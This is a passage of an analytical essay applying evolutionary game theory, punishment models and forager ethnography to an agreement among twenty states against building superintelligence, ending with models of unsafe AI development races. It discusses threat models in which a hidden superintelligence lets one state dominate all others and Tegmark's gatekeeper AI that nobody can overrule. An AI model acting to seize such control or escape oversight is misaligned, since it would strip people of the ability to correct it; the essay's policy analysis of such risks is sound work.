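A strategy can be unstable in the long run and still be very resilient in the meantime. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, compared strategies by the smallest share of the population that each needs to withstand invasion by other strategies. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate against defection need the smallest share. The less a strategy's users cooperate with one another, the larger the share it needs, and pure defection needs the largest.

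Their 2001 paper examines which strategies persist under any learning process, even one in which everyone copies whoever did best last time. When the future matters enough, no strategy can do this if it reacts only to how a partner treated the player using it. Players also have to react to how others treat third parties. The simplest rule that works assigns everyone good or bad standing. Everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by cooperating with those in good standing and punishing those in bad standing. Under this rule, the forgiving player who ignored the opening defection would lose its good standing for failing to punish the defector.

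With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very patient players, such a rule is secure once two thirds of the population follow it. The worst case is an invader that exploits its fellow invaders, earning 5 from each of them and 1 from each of the rule's followers, who punish it. A follower earns 3 from other followers and 1 from invaders. If a third of the population are invaders, both groups average 2.33, and with fewer invaders the followers earn more. Among twenty states, the agreement could therefore survive six simultaneous defections if the other fourteen followed the rule and all twenty were equally strong.

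Bendor and Swistak prove that the rule also requires members to keep monitoring indefinitely and exempt nobody, because someone could exploit any gap. Members must also agree on who is in bad standing. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) examined groups whose members cooperate with people of good reputation. No single norm can keep out players who cooperate at random if observers form their opinions separately, but observers who synchronise their opinions can tell these players from those who follow the norm and exclude them. For the twenty states, this favours a joint inspectorate that publishes one finding, rather than twenty intelligence services that each reach their own.

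### When the population is small

Maynard Smith's test assumes a population so large that chance averages out, and twenty states are far too few for that. If two strategies earn the same payoff and states copy each other at random, the chance that a strategy newly adopted by one state spreads to *k* states before it disappears is 1/*k*. Unconditional cooperation becomes dangerous when about nine of the twenty states adopt it, so each new adoption has roughly an 11% chance of spreading that far. In a population of a thousand, it would have to reach about 445 members, and the chance would be about 0.2%. The larger population has more members who might start such a spread, so it isn't safe forever, but the spread takes far longer, which leaves more time to correct it.

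Chance can also carry a strategy through a stage in which it does worse than the others. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reviews the mathematics of such populations. The best-known result in this mathematics is the one-third law, which Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and Fudenberg published in 2004. It concerns two strategies that each resist the other when common, like tit-for-tat and constant defection. An invader's tipping point is the share of the population above which it earns more than the strategy it is invading. If strategy made no difference to payoff, a single player's strategy would take over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*. The law states that a lone invader has a better chance than this if its tipping point is below one third, and a worse chance if it is above. The law is exact only for large populations in which payoffs have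 a weak influence on who copies whom. The threshold is one third because an invader meets its own kind about a third of the time, on average over the whole course of a possible takeover.

At a discount factor of 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player has a tipping point of about 6%, so selection helps it take over from defectors, while a lone defector among tit-for-tat players has a tipping point of 94%, so selection works against it. The exact formula for a population of twenty gives the same results. Tit-for-tat beats rare defectors at any discount factor above 0.5, but the defector's tipping point falls below one third when the discount factor is under about 0.56. Between 0.5 and about 0.56, an order that passes the invasion test in an infinite population would give a lone defector better than neutral odds of taking over a finite one.

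### Who pays for punishment

The forgiving player in Boyd and Lorberbaum's example is a second-order free rider, someone who cooperates but leaves it to others to punish defectors. Among the twenty states, this would be a government that keeps the ban but goes on trading with a state under sanctions. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as suppliers of a public good, which cooperators who do not punish can exploit. If punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first, but it levels off when punishers are a modest share of the population.

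One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish, as the rule of good standing does. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* shows that this can sustain a rule whether or not it benefits the group. If members punish everyone who breaks the rule and everyone who declines to punish, each member obeys as long as obeying is less of a burden than being punished. Bendor and Swistak likewise found that rules under which players cooperate only a small part of the time can be stable. The twenty states could become just as firmly locked into a rule against inspecting one another's laboratories, so strong enforcement shows that an order can last but not that it keeps anyone safe.

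A second remedy is to pay for enforcement in advance. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared individual punishment with a standing fund. Members pay for individual punishment only when they punish someone, but they pay into the fund before they know whether anyone will defect, as a county pays its sheriff in years without crime. The fund seems wasteful when nobody defects, and if it punishes only those who fail to contribute to the common effort, individual punishment prevails. If it also punishes those who do not pay into it, players switch to the fund and cooperation is more stable. Missing payments to the fund are visible every year, whereas unwillingness to punish individually becomes visible only after someone defects.

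In the model, either kind of punishment emerges only if players can stay out of the joint venture. Players who stay out can't be exploited, so cooperation can restart from them. A state that leaves an AI agreement doesn't have this safety, because it can still end up under the control of whoever wins the race to superintelligence. States would therefore have to negotiate an enforcement fund for AI, although once it existed, its visible payments would help to keep it going. Its budget would also need protection in quiet years, when governments are tempted to cut their own monitoring.

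*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) adds a way for punishers to find out who else will act before they act themselves, as governments routinely do. Members of a group of 18 first signal, at some cost, whether they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others have signalled that they are willing. Each punisher's cost also falls with the square of the number of punishers. A lone punisher's cost might be 1.5 times the cost of cooperating. If ten act together, each bears a hundredth of that, and their combined cost is a tenth of it.

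When cooperation gives the group twice what the cooperators give up, punishers who will act with fewer than three others die out. If they act only when at least three others join them, a stable mixture of punishers and free riders can exist. The mixture lasts because punishers gain in groups that have exactly as many of them as needed, where punishment and cooperation would both end if any one of them withdrew. In a group with one more punisher than needed, each would do better by letting the others punish. Raising the number required makes punishers more common in the stable mixture, but it also makes punishment harder to establish, because more willing punishers must be present at the start. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles find that punishment can still spread when rare if group members are somewhat related, as they were among hunter-gatherers. States are not related in this way, though alliances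 may make some of them more willing to act together.

Under this model, the twenty states could form a pact in which each promises to impose sanctions only if, say, at least nine others do too. No state then risks imposing them alone. But if exactly ten are willing, a defector can stop the sanctions altogether by bribing or frightening just one of them. With a few more members, the coalition can lose one and still impose sanctions, but each member then has a reason to hope that the others will manage without it.

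### When the invader grows

In all these models, a rare invader is also a weak one. It may earn more or less than its neighbours, but it cannot change the game, and it takes over only as others copy it or its descendants replace them. A state that builds a superintelligence can subdue the rest without being copied, even if it remains one state in twenty. Cooperation could return after defection in García and van Veelen's simulations, but it would not return here, because that requires players who are still free to change their strategies.

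The growth also undermines a condition in Bendor and Swistak's proof. A norm of cooperation is stable only if punishment leaves an offender worse off than if it had cooperated, however the offender responds. A dominant state could still lose its good standing under the rule, but this would have no effect on it.

A simple calculation shows how long the others have. Give each of the twenty states a strength of 1, and suppose that the stronger side wins. Nineteen states that work together perfectly have a strength of 19. If quarrels, delays and duplicated effort halve their efficiency, they have 9.5, so they can stop a rival that is up to 9.5 times as strong as one member. Now let the defector's strength double every three months while theirs stands still. It reaches 9.5 after

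3 × log₂(9.5) ≈ 9.7 months.

The nineteen therefore have less than ten months from the start of the growth to discover the project, agree on a response and carry it out. The number of states needed to respond rises throughout that period.

| Months since growth began | Defector's strength | States needed to match it at half efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 16 |
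| 12 | 16 | 32 |

A pact with a fixed quorum of ten would be more than large enough in the sixth month but too small by the seventh, when the defector's strength is about 5 and rising. Free riding is also most tempting early on. In the third month, four of the nineteen states could stop the project, so each can reasonably hope that others will do it. By the ninth month almost every state is needed, which removes that excuse for staying out, but acting has become far more dangerous. If the group discovers the project in the sixth month and takes three months to organise, it needs sixteen members instead of the eight that would have been enough at discovery.

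Full cooperation would extend the original window of 9.7 months by only three months, to 12.7. If the nineteen states eliminated all their inefficiency, their strength would double from 9.5 to 19, and the defector would need one more doubling to catch up. Ninety-nine states at half efficiency would have about 17 months, so five times as many members would add roughly seven months. Halving the defector's growth rate, so that it doubles every six months, would extend the original window to 19.5 months. In this example, measures that slow a project down, such as limits on the chips a state can accumulate, therefore help more than a perfect alliance.

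The stronger side may not always win. If attackers need three times the defender's strength, the nineteen can stop a rival only while its strength is below about 3.2, which gives them five months. They would have longer if a small attack on a critical point, such as the power supply of one data centre, were enough to disable the project.

Growth may also speed up if the system helps improve itself. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the window shrinks to about 7.7 months, and full cooperation adds only six weeks.

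The nineteen could resume their own development. Suppose they do so after discovering the project in the sixth month, and double their strength every six months, half as fast as the defector. They would then remain stronger than the defector until about the middle of the fourteenth month, nearly four months longer than if they had not resumed. In the meantime, all twenty states would be building the systems they had agreed not to build.

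## Small societies without rulers

Nomadic hunter-gatherers have long practised something like the joint enforcement that the twenty states would need. They live in bands, small groups of families that move camp several times a year, and nobody in a typical band can give orders to another household. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that this equality takes constant effort. He thinks that people share the African great apes' tendency to form hierarchies, and that band members stay equal only by combining against anyone who tries to dominate them. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members jointly dominate the strong.

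A man who tries to dominate a band may gain obedience, more meat or other men's wives. None of these protects him from the others, who camp beside him and see most of what he does. They can therefore start with mild sanctions and wait to see whether he stops.

### From ridicule to killing

The mildest sanction is ridicule, and the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert use it before anyone has done anything wrong. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal says that he saw nothing, or "maybe just a tiny one". The people who help carry the meat home complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see others as his servants, and that his pride may one day lead him to kill somebody. The ridicule is supported by a property rule under which the owner of the first arrow to hit the animal distributes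 the meat. Because men often swap arrows, the best hunter may have no say in how his own kill is shared.

Bands can also simply disobey. Jean Briggs, another anthropologist, lived with a band of fewer than thirty Utku in the Canadian Arctic. The band's religious leader began telling people when to stand during services. They obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him until he gave up. Standing was no hardship, but Boehm thinks they worried about where such orders might lead.

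The next sanction was social distance, which Briggs experienced herself. Visiting sportsmen had ruined one of the band's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other, and she argued with them angrily. The Utku considered anger dangerous, and for months they hardly visited her tent. They relented when someone explained that she had been trying to protect them. The band had made the kind of false accusation that can wreck an agreement between states, but its sanction was mild enough to reverse.

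Expulsion was more serious, since a person living alone in the Arctic would almost certainly die, although some fugitives survived by forming colonies of outcasts. The last resort was killing. The Netsilik, another Arctic people, once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* cites a study of 22 homicides among the !Kung, in four of which the community seems to have approved the killing of a violent person. Most of the 22 were private killings, so these bands were much better at preventing domination than at preventing violence, and an order among nuclear powers could not tolerate violence at a similar rate.

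It is hard to know how often the sanctions worked. In 1981 Boehm began surveying hundreds of small societies, including foragers and tribes that farmed or herded animals. Good reports were scarce, so he used any that were informative instead of drawing a proper sample. Several hundred books and papers on foragers contained only a few detailed accounts of a band confronting someone who seriously tried to dominate it. He looked for counterexamples and concluded that the main political actors were probably equals in all small nomadic bands. But anthropologists usually stayed for a year or two and could easily miss a rare crisis, including one that the group lost.

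Other scholars also dispute the theory. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten objected to the term "reverse dominance hierarchy". Robert Kelly denies that people have an innate drive to dominate, and attributes inequality to individuals' efforts to maximise their reproductive success. Boehm replies that natural selection favours such a drive when animals compete face to face. Changing what people can gain by dominating might be enough to keep them equal if Kelly is right, but if Boehm is right, some people will keep trying to dominate and the others will always have to watch for them.

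Equality in these societies applied mainly to adult men, and husbands often dominated their wives. An Ona man in Tierra del Fuego told a visiting scientist that his people had many chiefs: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." Similarly, governments that treated one another as equals could still dominate their own citizens.

### How alliances produce equality

Equality may also arise among individuals who, unlike Boehm's bands, never aim for it. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated a group whose members differ greatly in strength, from almost 0 to 10. Every so often, two members fight over status or resources. Each bystander has a 50% chance of noticing and may then join one side. Bystanders are more likely to help those they like, but have a 5% chance of helping even someone they feel neutral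 about. Members who win a fight together like each other more, those who fight on opposite sides like each other less, and these feelings fade with time.

Numbers matter more than individual strength. A side with *n* members, whose average strength is *s*, has a combined strength of

*S* = *s* × *n*²,

and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total. A man of strength 3 who fights alone has a 23% chance against a man of strength 10. Two men of strength 3 have a 55% chance against the same opponent, and three have a 73% chance.

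Alliances form suddenly in this model. A slight increase in group size, awareness of fights or readiness to interfere can take the group from no alliances to one whose members always support each other. These members do about equally well whatever their strength, but people outside the alliance may do much worse. One alliance can absorb everyone only if newcomers inherit the friendships of their parents or role models. Larger alliances win more fights, so their members have more offspring or imitators, and within several generations the whole group may belong to one alliance. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes a similar sudden change in another model, and points out that the 2008 model has no explicit link to the development of language.

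An alliance of everyone can also collapse. In some simulations it broke up soon after absorbing the last outsider, because its members had been bonding by winning fights against outsiders and now had only one another to fight. The egalitarian state is also stable only if fights improve feelings on average. With the standard settings, winning together adds 1 to how much two members like each other, losing together adds 0.5, and being on opposite sides subtracts 0.5 from the winner's feelings and 0.5 from the loser's. The average of these four changes is +0.125. If losing together subtracted 0.5 instead, the average would be −0.125, and the egalitarian state could not be stable. An agreement that included all twenty states would have no outsiders to unite against, and it might not survive a failed round of sanctions if the members blamed each other.

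The square law would give the twenty states much more time. Nineteen fully cooperating states would be a match for a defector 361 times as strong as one of them, instead of 19 times. If the defector's strength doubled every three months, they would have 25.5 months to stop it instead of 12.7. But the law fits fights in which many people can attack one person at once. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that it stopped applying when control of weapons, information and food began to matter more than the number of allies, which would help explain why hierarchical states replaced egalitarian societies. Nineteen ordinary AGIs might be little better than one at seeing through a superintelligence's plans.

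### Why bystanders step in

Individuals in the 2008 model help their friends without considering the harm to themselves. Gavrilets's later model, *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), tests whether natural selection could favour helping a stranger. Each time an individual finds a resource, a bully may try to take it. If fights cause serious harm, weaker owners give way and the strong end up with far more. A third individual sees each dispute and may help the owner. The helper risks injury and gets none of the resource, so its direct payoff is never above zero.

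Helping can still pay, because reproductive success is relative. An individual *i* with resources *R*ᵢ has a share of the group's offspring equal to

*R*ᵢ^*β* / Σ*R*ⱼ^*β*,

where the sum covers the whole group. When *β* is above 1, someone with twice the resources has more than twice the offspring. Suppose that *β* is 2 and that three individuals have 10 units each, which gives each a third of the offspring. If one of them takes 5 units from another, the third still has 10 units, but its share falls to 100/(225 + 25 + 100), or 29%. It would do better to give up one of its own units to prevent the theft.

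This incentive shrinks as the group grows. Preventing the same theft is worth about 0.27 units to each bystander in a group of ten, and about 0.13 in a group of twenty. The incentive is stronger when the contest is steeper, and raising *β* from 2 to 4 in the group of twenty nearly triples the value, to 0.37. A race in which a small lead in AI could decide the outcome resembles a contest with a very high *β*, so other states would have good reason to intervene even if the defector had taken nothing from them yet.

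In Gavrilets's simulations, helping evolved only when two allies fighting together were at least eight times as strong as their average member, compared with four times under the square law. It was also more likely to evolve where the existing hierarchy was steep and individuals could judge one another's strength accurately. Once helping evolved, bullying became much rarer but never disappeared. The result did not depend on kinship, reciprocity or reputation.

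The two models give opposite results for group size. In the first, a larger group has more fights, which give members more chances to form bonds. In the second, helping evolves more easily in small groups, where each bystander suffers more from a bully's success. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* supports the second result with a related game in which players either fight or give way. Governments weigh what they stand to gain and lose, so the second model is probably the better guide to their behaviour. It suggests that an agreement among a few states would work better than one among many.

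### Punishment in the laboratory

Experiments show that people will pay to punish strangers. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), 240 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens per round and could keep or invest them in a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. If all four invested everything, each finished with 32 tokens, but a player who invested nothing while the others invested everything finished with 44. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. When players could spend one token to take three from another member, more than four fifths did so at least once, mostly against people who had invested less than average. Investment rose when punishment was possible and declined when it was not.

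Punishment worked less well in some places. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, players punished high investors about as much as low investors, possibly out of revenge. When punishment was possible, players invested about 18 of their 20 tokens on average in Boston but only about 6 in Athens, where the option to punish did not increase investment. States under sanctions might similarly retaliate against whichever government enforced the rules most actively. An agreement would therefore need to settle in advance who may punish whom.

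People also punish when nobody has broken a rule. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports an experiment in which subjects had no common project but still paid to lower or raise other people's incomes. Inequality strongly affected how often they did so and by how much. A dislike of inequality could make states quick to act against one that was getting ahead, but it could also lead them to punish a state that had grown rich honestly. In all these experiments, the target remained as easy to punish as before, unlike a state that has built a superintelligence.

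### How equality gave way to hierarchy

Bruce Knauft, another anthropologist, describes the history of human hierarchy as a U-shaped curve. It starts high with apes, falls during a very long period of forager equality, and rises again with chiefdoms and states, which spread from about five thousand years ago. A common explanation for the later rise is stored wealth. Fresh meat soon spoils, so a good hunter loses little by sharing it. But a man with a full granary can guard the grain, leave it to his children, and feed followers who help him acquire more. The egalitarian foragers James Woodburn described fit this account, since they stored little food and shared large game widely.

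But Boehm found the same political equality among tribes that farmed or herded animals, including the Navajo, whose sheep are wealth that can multiply. By his dates, chiefdoms spread thousands of years after human societies stopped being universally egalitarian. A few settled foraging societies had hierarchies without farming. Group size may also have been a cause of hierarchy. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, note that groups became much larger during the same period, which makes the effect of storage hard to isolate.

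Weapons may have either protected or undermined equality, depending on who could get them. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) includes lethal weapons among the innovations that gave an advantage to people who could persuade others. This makes sense if everyone can make a spear, because anyone can then kill even the strongest man while he sleeps. A weapon that only a ruler can afford has the opposite effect. Stored wealth seems to endanger equality most when it buys a few people the means to defeat everyone else. Widely available AGI might protect equality as spears may have, while a secret superintelligence might give whoever controls it the power of a ruler with exclusive weapons.

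### Tegmark's egalitarian utopia

The egalitarian utopia in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), would use advanced technology to recreate some of the bands' conditions. There are no patents or copyrights, and robots build whatever people want from free designs. Everyone receives the same basic income, which is enough for any reasonable need but prevents hoarding. A network of brain implants called Vertebrane monitors what people see and hear, and can temporarily stop them from moving if they seem about to commit a crime.

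The equality of strength is fragile. One person's income might not buy enough computing power to build a superintelligence, but thousands of people could pool theirs. They would also start from the best existing research, because all designs are free. Free designs would help others catch up, but only if the group published its improvements.

Vertebrane can detect more than any neighbour in a camp could, but it connects only people who agree to join. A defector could refuse the implant or work with others who had refused it. Whoever controlled the network could also dominate everyone connected to it by paralysing them. Punishment would be easy, but people would no longer carry it out together. After relying on the network for decades, they might not know how to act together if it failed or somebody captured it.

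The utopia does best at preventing wealth from compounding. People have little reason to earn more, and they would find it hard to do so while competing with free goods. But a self-improving AI can grow without a market.

Tegmark says the scenario may be "unstable and untenable in the long term", because continuing technological progress would eventually produce superintelligence. He notes that *Manna* never explains why superintelligence doesn't already exist. Vertebrane might become superintelligent as people improve it. Many of the novel's characters live almost entirely in virtual worlds, and they might copy their minds into computers and keep expanding them. Either development could end the order without anyone trying to dominate it. His remedy is the gatekeeper, an AI that prevents any other superintelligence from appearing. People would then remain equal to one another, but they would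 all depend on a machine that none of them could overrule.

A hidden AI project would remove the conditions that protected the bands. Its builders could grow stronger while the others still thought everyone was equal. Bystanders would have a powerful motive to stop it, but they could not judge its strength, and being able to do so was one of the conditions for helping in Gavrilets's second model. They would also have less time for mild sanctions. A bully whom the band mocks, ignores and shuns for nine months is no stronger afterwards, but if the twenty states spent nine months on protests, inspections and trade sanctions, the fast-growing defector of the earlier example would be eight times as strong by the time they turned to force.

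## Competing AI developers under sanctions

Delay also favours the defector when companies compete, because a company that skips safety work gets further ahead the longer its rivals spend objecting. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model of such a race, and the same group later added sanctions, rewards and promises to it. The defector in these models is a firm that ignores safety precautions to finish first.

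### The rules of the race

In the basic version, two firms race to complete *W* steps of development and win a prize *B*, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI. Each firm plays safe or unsafe in every round. Safe play costs *c* and moves the firm forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1, so a firm that always plays unsafe finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. In each round, the firms also split a small revenue *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the prize, and firms that finish together share it.

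A firm that always plays unsafe has probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. A firm that plays unsafe half the time faces half that risk.

A population of 100 firms plays this race in pairs, again and again. From time to time one firm compares its average payoff per round, *f*₁, with another's, *f*₂, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))),

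where *β* sets how much payoffs matter. If *β* is 0.1, a firm copies one that earns 10 more with probability 73%. Now and then a firm also tries a strategy at random, so the population never settles for good. The model predicts how much of the time it spends under each strategy.

### Why unsafe play spreads

Han and colleagues usually set *B* at 10,000, *W* at 100, *s* at 1.5, *b* at 4 and *c* at 1. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so the revenue and the safety cost hardly matter. Leaving them out gives these average payoffs per round for the firm on the left:

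| | Against a safe firm | Against an unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 150 × (1 − *p*ᵣ) | 75 × (1 − *p*ᵣ) |

The unsafe firm's figures start from 150 and 75 because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100.

Firms are better off if all play safe than if all play unsafe when 50 exceeds 75 × (1 − *p*ᵣ), which requires a disaster risk above 0.33. In general the condition is *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads only if it is risk-dominant, meaning that it is likelier to take over a population of unsafe firms than the reverse. In a large population, this requires the sum of the top row to exceed the sum of the bottom row:

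50 + 0 > (150 + 75) × (1 − *p*ᵣ).

The disaster risk must therefore be above 0.78, or 1 − 1/(3*s*) in general.

These two thresholds create three regions. Above a risk of 0.78, safe play is better for the firms and also spreads. The same is true of unsafe play below 0.33. Between the thresholds is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads although all the firms would earn more by playing safe. At a risk of 0.6, for example, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gets 60 for playing unsafe against a safe rival, 50 if both play safe, 30 if both play unsafe, and 0 for playing safe against an unsafe rival. At 0.7, a firm facing only safe rivals does best by playing safe, but unsafe play earns more once more than about 18% of firms have adopted it.

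Raising *s* to 3 moves the dilemma zone to between 0.67 and 0.89. Adding competitors widens the zone, because a single unsafe firm can take the prize from all the safe ones. At the original value of *s*, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 while the upper threshold rises to 0.94 with five firms in each race, and the same formula gives 0.99 for twenty.

### When it helps to copy a rival

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move, like tit-for-tat. It makes no difference in the short race, because the rival is half a step ahead by the time the conditional firm reacts. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival finishes first and takes the whole prize.

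The conditional strategy helps when the race is so long that revenue along the way matters more than the prize. With a million rounds and no monitoring, firms that always play safe are risk-dominant over unsafe ones only if the disaster risk is above 0.64. For conditional firms, the threshold is only 0.25. Part of this advantage comes from an assumption in the payoff formula that a conditional firm faces no risk of disaster, even while it copies an unsafe rival. If it faced the same risk as the rival, its threshold would be 0.5.

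Monitoring makes the conditional strategy unnecessary. If inspectors catch unsafe play in half of all rounds, and an offender earns nothing in those rounds, firms that always play safe win out at any level of disaster risk.

A race for control over everyone else counts as a short race, however many years it takes, because the prize is worth far more than any revenue earned along the way. In such a race, matching a rival's conduct or fining it one round's revenue would do little to deter it.

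### Sanctions that slow both sides

A stronger sanction slows the offender down. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added firms that play safe and punish any rival that played unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing also slows the punisher. The table applies their condition to the standard race, for sanctions that slow both sides by the same amount.

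| Speed that each side loses | Disaster risk above which punishers are risk-dominant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the unsafe firm stops completely, so it earns nothing when it meets a punisher, and the dilemma zone disappears. In most models of cooperation, punishment works only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. Here a sanction helps even if it also badly hurts the punisher, because nobody wins the race if no firm can finish.

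Firms that play safe but never punish, called second-order free riders, can still spread by chance. The population therefore cycles from unsafe firms to punishers to free riders and back to unsafe firms.

Sanctions that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little cause a different problem. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize, however small the disaster risk was. At a risk of 10%, firms would earn 67.5 per round if all played unsafe and 50 if all played safe. But a punisher earns about 70 against an unsafe firm and leaves it with almost nothing, so safe play takes over and average earnings fall by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and it happens because punishers react to every shortcut, whether or not it is dangerous. The model includes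 only the developers' payoffs, though, so the loss it shows is a loss to them.

Rewards avoid over-regulation. A rewarding firm slows its own development to speed up a safe rival's. If it gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to the rival's, rewarders are risk-dominant over unsafe firms at any disaster risk above 0.44. Safe firms that accept help and give none always outcompete rewarders, so rewarders stay rare. When the risk is low, unsafe firms soon displace those free riders, which restores the more profitable outcome. Rewards reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone more than punishment does only if they slow the giver substantially and speed up the recipient by much more. When both are available, punishers displace rewarders.

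Rules can also be too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it to a particular use. In some cases, a minimum safety standard imposed on the second company leads the first to invest less in safety, which makes the product less safe than it would be without regulation. In other cases, both companies would have reason to ask for regulation, because a suitable standard lets each rely on the other to contribute to safety, making the product safer and both companies richer.

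### Punishing only broken promises

Regulators could avoid over-regulation if they knew the disaster risk in advance, but they often learn how dangerous a technology is only after companies have deployed it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting two firms choose, before a race, whether to promise each other that they will develop AI safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only firms that break it face punishment.

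The population now contains five strategies. Some firms promise to play safe, keep their promise and punish cheats. Others promise and keep their word but don't punish. A third group promises to play safe but plays unsafe. The last two groups refuse to promise; one plays safe anyway, and the other openly plays unsafe. The first two groups play unsafe if their rival refuses to promise.

The payoffs explain why this works. Two punishers who have promised earn 50 each. An openly unsafe firm earns 75 × (1 − *p*ᵣ) whether it faces another openly unsafe firm or a punisher, because the punisher responds to its refusal by playing unsafe too. Apart from the small cost of making a promise, punishers therefore do better than openly unsafe firms exactly when 50 exceeds 75 × (1 − *p*ᵣ). Safe play is better for everyone under the same condition, so the firms' choices reveal whether it holds.

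The simulations broadly agree that openly unsafe firms dominate at low risk, punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and firms that play safe without promising dominate at high risk. This holds whether punishers give up 0.3 or 1 of their own speed to reduce a cheat's speed by 1, although some cheats survive when punishers give up more speed. An outside institution that punishes only broken promises has a similar effect. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the schemes across many speeds and risks and finds that punishing only after a promise greatly reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone without suppressing it at low risk.

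The scheme works only if punishers notice a broken promise and can still slow the developer that broke it. It also needs every serious competitor to join. If nine of ten firms promise and the tenth refuses, the nine can either abandon safety and race too, or hold back and let the tenth win.

### If the prize can be won only once

In all these models, firms that lose a race survive, copy the winner and race again. If one firm gained permanent control, this process would end, and the share of time a population spends under each strategy would no longer be meaningful.

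The case for taking risks would also weaken if the prize lasted forever. Unsafe play is collectively better below a disaster risk of 0.33 only because the model averages payoffs per round, so finishing in two thirds of the time raises the prize's value per round by half. A permanent prize gains far less from arriving early. If a round takes a week, unsafe play brings the prize forward by about 33 weeks. For firms that discount the future by 5% a year, this adds about 3% to its value, so joint unsafe play is better for them only if the disaster risk is below about 3%.

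The temptation to cheat remains large. If the whole prize is worth 100, two safe firms can expect 50 each, while a firm that cheats a safe rival can expect 100 × (1 − *p*ᵣ). Cheating is therefore the better choice at any risk below 50%. If the firm thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, that threshold rises to 67%. The firms now face a dilemma at almost every risk level between 3% and 67%.

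Detection also matters more. The model's punishers see each unsafe move one round later, which is almost immediate in a race of 100 rounds. A firm that hid its shortcuts for 60 rounds would have completed 90 of the 100 steps. Cutting its speed from 1.5 to 0.5 steps per round at that point would delay its victory by only 13 rounds.

In the basic model, a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. In one extension of the 2019 model, the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff. This does not change the thresholds for short races, because a safe firm that is losing to an unsafe one already earns almost nothing. In long races, it makes unsafe play more common, because firms copy whoever earns more and a shared disaster narrows the safe firm's advantage. Even in this extension, a disaster harms only the two racing firms and not the other 98.

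### When a disaster ends the race for everyone

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose all future profits if either causes a disaster. Each firm can change how fast it develops capability at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only if the leading firm has passed that level.

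Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race at full speed, and that *g* is 0.5. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 5% a year without danger. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so with a constant hazard both firms prefer that both pace once racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. They may still race, however. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, that racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

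These firms restrain themselves without any sanction. But the model has no final prize, and a firm that gets ahead earns more without eliminating its rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines a shared disaster with a prize for leadership. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

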